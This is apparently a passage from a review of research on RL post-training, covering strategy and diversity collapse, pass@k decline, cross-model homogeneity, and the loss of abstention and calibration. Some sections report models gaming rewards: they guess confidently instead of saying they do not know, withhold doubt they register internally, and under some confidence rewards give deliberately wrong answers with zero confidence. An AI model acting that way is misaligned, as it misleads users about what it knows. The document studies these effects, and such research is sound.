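Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that losing a rare method eventually damages accuracy, even if the common method works. With five common RLVR recipes, they saw accuracy improve for a while and then drop abruptly. They attribute the drop to a loss of strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training updates strengthen or weaken together. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, these groups largely matched solution methods that a person would recognise.

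Their explanation combines two theorems. Under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of responses, training is very likely to concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy. But a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies across all questions to sustain a given accuracy, so accuracy falls if training leaves it with fewer. The second theorem requires questions with varied answers, so it does not cover GPQA, a science test with four options per question. On GPQA, strategies can become concentrated without a collapse in accuracy. The researchers also expect some other runs to avoid collapse, because concentration is very likely but not certain. A KL penalty may not prevent collapse if its weight, β, is small relative to the reward gap.

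Huang and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no extra training. For each response in a group, they calculate a vector showing how reinforcing that response would change the model's output scores. They then divide the squared length of the vectors' sum by the sum of their squared lengths. This ratio is 1 if the responses are largely independent and rises as their vectors align. The researchers set the warning threshold at 1.013, and in their runs the ratio crossed it before accuracy collapsed.

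They developed Mesh Learning to prevent the collapse. For each training question, a separate language model writes four short suggestions, each for a different method, so that the training responses cover several strategies. An extra term in the objective then holds back strategies that are growing faster than the rest. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for the best of the other recipes, a difference of only four questions out of 30. The gains on MATH-500 and GPQA were between 2 and 3 points. Adding the suggestions to other recipes without the extra term brought little or no improvement, which suggests that preserving the strategies matters more than introducing them.

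### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

If a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, solving it is a minority behaviour. Researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, to test whether such successes survive training. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A success rate of 1% therefore gives a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%.

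RLVR usually raises pass@1, and often lowers pass@k when k is large. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that this decline shows RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can do. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same decline but disputed the conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for roughly 20 passes over about 7,500 maths problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using no KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the base model, by a GRPO-trained model and by one trained with their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating.

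| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

On MATH-500, the base model had already overtaken the GRPO-trained model at eight attempts per problem. The decline was larger on OlympiadBench, another competition set, where REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, cut pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%. The trained model is still better for someone who asks once, but the base model may be better for someone who can generate hundreds of answers and check them automatically.

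Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to overtraining. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the answers it already favours. Over the run, the share of training problems with at least seven correct attempts out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth and twentieth training pass, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and a second hard test rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In the methods table above, the rare method likewise loses most of its share after the failures have nearly gone.

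A model can also learn to solve new problems while its average declines. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. As training went on, the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that the base model could solve. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the base model's.

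These results are evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but they don't establish that it creates abilities the base model lacked entirely. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. So the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems very occasionally, and the trained model may still solve some of the lost ones at a similar rate. Part of the gain in single-attempt scores also has little to do with reasoning. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in a response, the base model's scores rose on every test, so some of its apparent errors were formatting errors.

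There is stronger evidence that much of the decline is avoidable. Bayesian Boundary Gating weights each problem by how much further training on it should raise pass@k. For k = 256 and groups of eight attempts, about 97% of the total weight falls on problems where every attempt failed. GRPO would learn nothing from these groups, but Bayesian Boundary Gating makes the wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers it didn't sample, including correct ones. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four tests, though its first-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower than GRPO's.

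Stopping training early also helps and needs no new algorithm. Chen and colleagues used a training method that already puts less weight on correct answers. Pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 78.5% for the base model to 77.4% after five passes over the training data and 73.7% after 20. Pass@1 rose from 36.3% after five passes to 38.5% after 20. They used 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set, so the best stopping point could be quite different for a larger model or a broader mix of tasks.

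## How much variety is lost, at which stage, and does creativity go with it?

Pass@k works only for problems with a right answer. For requests with many good answers, such as a story or advice, researchers measure how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. A stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3 found that the finished assistants kept little more than a third of the base model's variety in meaning. Part of the lost variety consisted of errors, though, and an automated judge nearly always preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's.

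### What the measures capture and what they miss

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applies four measures of diversity to 16 generated responses per prompt. The simplest counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and adjusts for length, because longer texts contain more of them. Rewording counts as variety under this measure, so 16 paraphrases of one story can score well.

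Embedding distance compares meaning instead. A separate network turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The distance is 0 for two responses with the same embedding and close to 1 for unrelated ones. The measure is the average distance over all pairs of responses.

The third measure looks for contradictions. For each pair of responses, a classifier estimates the probability that one follows from the other (entailment) and the probability that it contradicts the other. The score is

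1 − average(P(entailment) − P(contradiction))

The score is 0 if the responses all imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict each other more than they agree. A high score could mean that the model presents several views or just that it is inconsistent. The classifier also compares each sentence only with the one in the same position in the other response, so two responses that make the same points in a different order may look unrelated.

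The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different responses a set contains. It starts from a 16-by-16 table of embedding similarities, divides every entry by 16 and takes the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all the responses are the same and 16 if they are all unrelated. It uses the same embeddings as the distance measure, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

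None of these measures is sensitive to rare behaviours. If eight of the 16 responses express one idea and the other eight express a completely unrelated one, the Vendi score is 2 and the average distance is 0.53. If 15 express the first idea and only one expresses the second, the Vendi score is 1.26 and the average distance is 0.125. Losing that single response would lower the Vendi score by only 0.26, and a behaviour with a rate of 1% will usually be absent from the 16 responses anyway. The measures also can't show which response disappeared.

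Embedding similarity matches human judgement only loosely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning and in form (how a response is written and laid out). Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the responses sentence by sentence using the same embedding model. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but annotators rated its similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

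### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage of post-training, which helps researchers find the stage at which variety is lost. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, from three lineages that start from the same base model. They tested the models on 15 tasks that ranged from summaries and programming to stories and contested topics.

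Think models reason step by step before they answer. Their SFT uses about 2.3 million reasoning examples from the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT starts from the Think model after its SFT stage. It uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. Both types of model then go through DPO and RLVR. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

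The table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct ends up slightly narrower than Think by this measure, although the paper's abstract describes Think as losing more variety overall. The sampling settings don't explain the losses, because all the models used a temperature of 0.6. Raising the base model to its recommended 1.0 would have made the starting point even more varied.

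Earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early controlled experiment in which Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text. Reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied than SFT did, in both wording and embeddings. Other researchers found the largest loss at DPO for stories, or at SFT for reasoning. The Olmo results suggest that the findings differ partly because a stage can only remove the variety that earlier stages left. DPO removed little from Think, which SFT had already narrowed, and much more from Instruct.

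The Instruct row also omits a partial recovery. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, whose variety had fallen to 38% of the base model's level, and raised it to 62%. More fine-tuning on different data therefore restored some of the lost variety, but DPO then removed most of what had been restored.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss of variety to its narrow data. Two related teachers tend to write similar answers, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who value variety to use more teachers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The two datasets also differ in subject matter and in whether they include reasoning, and the two SFT runs started from different models. Since both lineages finished with nearly the same level of variety, broader data may only postpone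 the loss until DPO.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models also learned much less. On the GSM8K school maths problems, the six versions answered between 50% and 61% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The type of reward also made some difference. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while one rewarded for working code kept 88%. But a second code version, trained for longer, kept more than the first on most tasks, so the type of reward can't fully explain the differences.

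The researchers also tested whether Think's habit of reasoning first was restricting its answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped by 18 points and variety stayed the same. On TL;DR, where the model summarises Reddit posts, variety measured by embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But an automated judge preferred these summaries to human-written ones only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so much of the recovered variety may be bad summaries. The researchers conclude that variety did not return on any task and that the loss therefore lies in the model's weights, but the TL;DR result in their own table contradicts the first of these claims.

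On open-ended tasks, the wording often became more varied while the meaning converged. For stories, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance, which measures difference in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The first score may have started low partly because base models tend to repeat themselves. Anyone who measured only the wording would have missed the convergence in meaning. On GSM8K, both measures fell.

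The results for contested topics are the most relevant to minority viewpoints. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes many questions about values, embedding distance fell by 78% in both Think and Instruct. The contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 in Think, so its responses still disagreed slightly more than they agreed. In Instruct it fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's remaining contradictions reflect a range of opinions or incoherence. They also didn't classify the responses by viewpoint, so their results don't show which opinions became rarer. A model could lose an unpopular opinion entirely and keep a high score by varying how it expresses the popular one.

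The study measures all these losses relative to the base model, so it would not show whether pre-training had already made the model less varied than the text it learned from.

### How much of the loss is lost error?

The main objection to these figures is that wrong answers add variety. A model that makes many different mistakes on a maths problem will look more varied than one that always solves it, but losing those mistakes is an improvement.

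Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured variety among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones. Comparing the two measurements shows whether training removed only errors or made correct answers more alike.

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83% |
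| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | less than 10% |

The objection is therefore right about HumanEval and mostly wrong about IFEval. The ranking of the tasks is more reliable than the percentages. Dividing the average drops in the paper's appendix gives about 65% for MBPP instead of 38%, perhaps because the two calculations weight the problems differently. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems within 16 attempts, so the comparison covers two dozen problems at most. Embeddings may also miss differences between programs. A measure based on code structure fell from 0.93 to 0.59 among correct MBPP programs, which suggests that Think writes them in fewer ways.

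Correct maths answers had little variety to lose. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7, compared with 1.3 for Think's. The base model's variety still helped when the researchers took the most common answer out of 16. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, because its mistakes were scattered, while Think's rose by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%.

Shypula and colleagues approach the objection differently, arguing that variety matters only among responses good enough to use. They count how many responses are both valid and different from the rest. Suppose an old model gives 16 answers, of which four are usable and all four differ. A new model gives 15 usable answers, with only six different ideas among them. The new model's usable answers are more repetitive, but the user has six ideas to choose from instead of four.

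In the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, preference-trained models often looked less varied than base or SFT models when quality was ignored, but they produced more variety in total among usable responses. This held for both programming and creative writing. One programming test asked for any program that could process a given type of input. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as different if they produced different outputs. The preference-trained models' valid programs were less varied as a group, but there were so many more of them that their total variety was still greater. In creative writing, an automated judge scored quality and similarity.

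This result fits the Olmo findings, since the good responses became more alike in both studies. A user who samples repeatedly may get more usable ideas from the trained model. But the result doesn't show that a particular rare idea survived, because six common ideas score higher than four that include an unusual one.

Better quality also does not seem to require such a large loss. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two reinforcement learning runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One run rewarded quality alone. The other multiplied each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differed from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming relied on the same pun, those two would each get two-thirds of their quality score, and the other two would get their full scores.

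| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Distinct responses per prompt | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reward for quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Reward for quality and variety | 5.49 | 55.2% |

The second run kept the variety and also improved quality more, according to an automated judge. A 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Before training, it recommended Amazon all four times to a user looking for a leather wallet. Afterwards, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. It also gave long justifications, although the user had asked for a single suggestion without the thought process.

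*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a comparable result with a different method, which assigns the model numbered roles and rewards each role for responses that differ from those of the other roles, provided they meet a minimum standard of quality. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different answers and the trained model gave 40. The trained model's average score on seven general tests was also 10.3 points higher. These methods reward only variety that their classifiers or embeddings can detect, which becomes a problem with stories.

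### Better stories, but fewer kinds of story

The Olmo base model's 16 stories per prompt had an average Vendi score of 6.9, the highest of any task. The finished Think and Instruct models both scored 2.6. The automated judge, GPT-4.1 mini, still preferred their stories to the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

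If the judge is right, a finished model is clearly better for someone who wants one story. But a user who asks for ten stories to choose from may get ten versions of much the same one, and ten people who each ask for one may also get much the same story. Comparing individual stories can't reveal this, because the similarity shows only across the whole set.

Most of the measured improvement came early. After SFT, Instruct won 93.1% of its comparisons with the base model and kept 51% of the base model's variety in stories. DPO and reinforcement learning added about four points to the win rate and reduced the variety to 37%. Because the base model is easy to beat, the win rate was already so high after SFT that it had little room to rise. These numbers are therefore only weak evidence that the later stages are a bad trade for fiction.

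Karouzos and colleagues cite *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) as evidence that base models are more varied. West and Potts make a stronger claim in that title, that base models are also more creative. The Olmo stories support this claim only if creativity means variety. If it means writing a story that a reader would choose, the base model lost almost every time.

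The narrowing can also affect what people write with a model's help. According to Shypula and colleagues, Padmakumar and He (2023) found that essays written with help from an RLHF model were less varied than those written with help from a base model.

Stories can become alike in ways that neither word counts nor embeddings are designed to detect. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines emotional arcs (how the mood changes over a story) and types of opening. Both became less varied even when the researchers used training methods designed to preserve diversity. They tentatively suggest that the preference data slightly favour certain patterns and that training amplifies them. If so, a method that keeps embedding distance high could still produce stories that all begin the same way.

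Reward models may contribute to the loss of variety by scoring some equally good responses above others. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating among responses of similar quality, and among those people disagreed about most. Part of the drop for similar-quality responses is statistical, because correlations shrink when scores are close together. But preference training magnifies small differences in reward, so arbitrary rankings of equally good stories would be enough to make some of them rare.

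Evidence from poetry suggests that models can produce more variety than they usually do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) sampled poems on a large scale and found that even very small models could rhyme thousands of different words, yet 1% of the rhyming pairs accounted for 30% to 50% of all the rhymes. Haiku also resembled one another far more than couplets did. The unusual rhymes had become rare but had not disappeared, and a small sample would have missed most of them.

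### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues argue that asking several models often fails to recover lost variety, because different models tend to give similar responses. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and sampled 50 responses from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a social media motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models returned the same sentence. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

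Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues use responses to unrelated prompts as a reference point, with similarities of about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be closer than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. This is two to three times the new baseline, so the effect is real but much smaller than the original comparison implied.

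In a plot of the responses, Jiang and colleagues had seen two main groups of metaphors for time, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of those responses, drawn from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, while the rest contained many rare metaphors. A new sample of 750 responses from 15 more recent models had a similar distribution, with rivers in 80.5%. However, much of its variety came from five models that tended to list several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used rivers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

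Nobody knows whether people would be more original than the models. People have long compared time to a river, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Their objection to the baseline is weaker against the Olmo study, because every version answered the same prompts. The distance between two different ideas on the same topic should therefore be roughly constant from stage to stage. Some of the fall could still come from a more uniform style, or from a base model's tendency to produce off-topic text.

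Measuring form separately gives a more detailed picture. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts using 25 measures. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_within is the average distance between two responses from the same model, D_between is the distance between responses from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between responses picked at random from all models and prompts. If N is 1, another model's response is no more different than a second response from the same model. If N is 0, it is as different as a random text.

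| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Response length | 0.43 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Type of opening | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.10 |

The models mostly said similar things in different words, and each began and ended responses in its own way. Switching to another model therefore changes the presentation much more than the content. This scale is relative, and the models differ somewhat more when compared by sentence-level meaning than by embeddings.

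Post-training contributes to the convergence. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at corresponding stages and found that the average embedding distance between the models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The models' wording also became more alike, but their use of headings and the ways they opened and closed responses diverged.

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to study three years of releases and found a significant fall in variety. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result, but the distance in sentence-level meaning rose by 9.6%. The difference between models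 changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them.

The trend was clearer among responses from the same model, which became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models also differed in size and architecture from year to year, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training alone caused the change.

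## Why do trained models stop saying that they do not know?

Most tests of language models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model therefore loses nothing by guessing, and reinforcement learning that uses the same scoring teaches it to guess. In experiments, this training made models abstain far less often, even on questions that had no answer. There is much less evidence about hedging, where a model gives an answer but expresses doubt about it.

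### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. If each wrong answer instead costs a point, guessing earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so abstaining is better. In general, if p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty for an error, guessing earns

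p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns zero, then answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

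*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about benchmark grading. Its first version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

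Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. The first three columns give the models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and come from OpenAI's article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*. The last column subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
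| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks change models indirectly, because developers choose data and algorithms that raise scores. They tested part of this argument on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they didn't. This technique reduced errors but also accuracy, so it would lower a model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the researchers stated the credit for abstaining in each prompt and scored the answers accordingly, the technique improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried.

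The experiment shows which techniques a leaderboard would favour, but it doesn't show that leaderboards made these models guess. The models abstained more when the prompt offered more credit for it, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the technique, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

### The hallucination tax

RLVR directly discourages abstaining, because the checker's score is the reward and an abstention never earns any. But the usual training sets contain only solvable problems, so a model that stops abstaining on unsolvable ones must be carrying over a habit it learned elsewhere.

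Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether this happens. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave them three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, and 246 problems from a new set called SUM. They made SUM by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for instance by deleting a number needed for the solution.

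Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Abstention fell for all four models on all three sets. After training, none of them abstained on more than 2% of the SUM problems, and the highest rate on any set was 16%.

The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, so the models had become less steerable, not just less likely to say it by default. However, Shi and colleagues counted only that exact reply, and only in the box for the final answer, so they would have counted "no solution" as a guess.

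To restore abstention, they replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them. The table shows each model after ordinary training and after training with this mix. The first three columns give abstention rates on unanswerable questions, and the last two give accuracy on ordinary maths problems, all in percent.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
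|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

On the other three maths sets, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, and in one case it rose by 2. The AMC set has only 40 problems, so a 10-point drop there amounts to four problems.

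The reward may explain some of the lost accuracy on ordinary problems. Abstaining on a solvable problem earned no reward, but it brought no penalty either. Suppose the model can't tell whether a hard problem is solvable, and would solve it 10% of the time if it were. With 10% unanswerable problems in the mix, abstaining earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so abstaining is already slightly better. With 50%, abstaining earns 0.5 and answering 0.05. At that ratio, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary problems was about 45%, compared with 55% after ordinary training, and Llama's was 25%, compared with 36%. Accuracy hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perhaps because it was better at recognising the altered problems.

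The training data also rewarded some mistaken abstentions. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that about 13% were faulty, for example because the problem still had an answer.

The study also has no answerable factual questions to compare with the 99% on SelfAware. Its five sets of answerable questions were all mathematical, so a model that had begun declining every factual question would have produced the same figure.

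### Reasoning models and missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers many more reasons to abstain. It has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. One example is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog, which omits the dog's weight even though the prescription depends on it.

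Researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models from which developers had built them, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Letting one model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally register that a problem is unsolvable and still not say so.

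Both of the reasoning models in that comparison had learned by imitating a teacher's reasoning, so the 24% drop isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues made a more informative comparison by following Tülu 3 through post-training. SFT and DPO mostly raised abstention above the base model's level, while RLVR lowered it. Post-training therefore taught this model much of its abstention and later removed some of it. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention fell sharply during SFT, possibly because the training data contained few such questions.

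Some reasoning models abstain more often than non-reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A later example is GPT-5 thinking mini, which abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions.

In a newer comparison, *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 52.2% of the unanswerable questions in the paper's main test, compared with 58.4% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The gap was much wider on another test, Abstain-QA, where the rates were 9.1% for R1 and 31.2% for V3. The effect therefore also appears in a large model trained with reinforcement learning, but its size depends heavily on the questions.

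### Do people and reward models punish doubt?

A hedge accompanies an answer, as in "probably 1912, but I'm not certain". A program that checks only the answer gives the same score with or without the hedge, so the scoring argument doesn't explain why hedges would disappear. A common explanation is that annotators dislike doubt and reward models learn to give hedged answers lower scores. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, presents this as a fact about RLHF. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are right.

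Neither paper measures the effect. A direct test would show annotators the same answer with and without a hedge, then score both versions with the reward model. Even a modest preference for the plain version would matter, since a 60–40 split is enough to reduce a behaviour's frequency from 10% to 0.2% at β = 0.1.

The Tülu results are evidence against a general form of the claim. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, and by that definition DPO increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. But Tülu is only one model family, and annotators might welcome doubt about an unanswerable question while disliking it elsewhere.

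A separate question is calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the model gave to the options matched its accuracy well before this training and less closely afterwards.

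Those probabilities are internal to the model, and users see only its words. DeVilling illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that assigns 70% confidence to 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it states all 50 as plain facts, the user has no warning about the 15 wrong ones.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained three small models with several rewards and measured the confidence that the models stated as a number. The models rewarded only for correctness generally overstated their confidence the most. Such a reward ignores the stated number, so it doesn't train the model to make that number accurate. Because the experiment used RLVR, it doesn't establish what RLHF does to stated confidence, and neither does the GPT-4 comparison.

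### Rewarding honest confidence

Tan and colleagues studied rewards that depend on both the answer and the stated confidence, c. One family, based on the Brier score for weather forecasts, gives

1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer

−kc² for a wrong one

where k sets how much confidence matters. A model with a chance p of being right earns the most, among honest attempts, by stating c = p. Its average reward is then

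p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1 this simplifies to p². The reward rises with the chance of being right, so the model should always make its answer as likely to be right as it can. Using this reward is also equivalent to running the earlier penalty test at every threshold and averaging the results, with more weight on the lower thresholds.

With k = 2, a model that has a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.12 for an honest attempt. It can get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Giving up in this way gets a higher average reward whenever p is below 50%, so this reward teaches the model to give up on hard questions. Log-1, another reward in the study, uses logarithms instead of squares and favours giving up when p is below about 65%.

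Both problems appeared in training. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's percentage accuracy on questions about supplied texts, after the researchers randomly removed two sources from those texts.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Some responses said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of maths problems, the last two rewards reduced accuracy to almost nothing. On another, the Brier reward with k = 2 barely reduced it, so a bad incentive doesn't always produce the bad behaviour. The Brier reward with k = 1 kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training on most of the datasets, and on the maths set where the researchers plotted calibration, the model's stated confidence was accurate.

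Tan and colleagues leave open how a model should respond to a question that has no answer. It could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or guess with almost no confidence.
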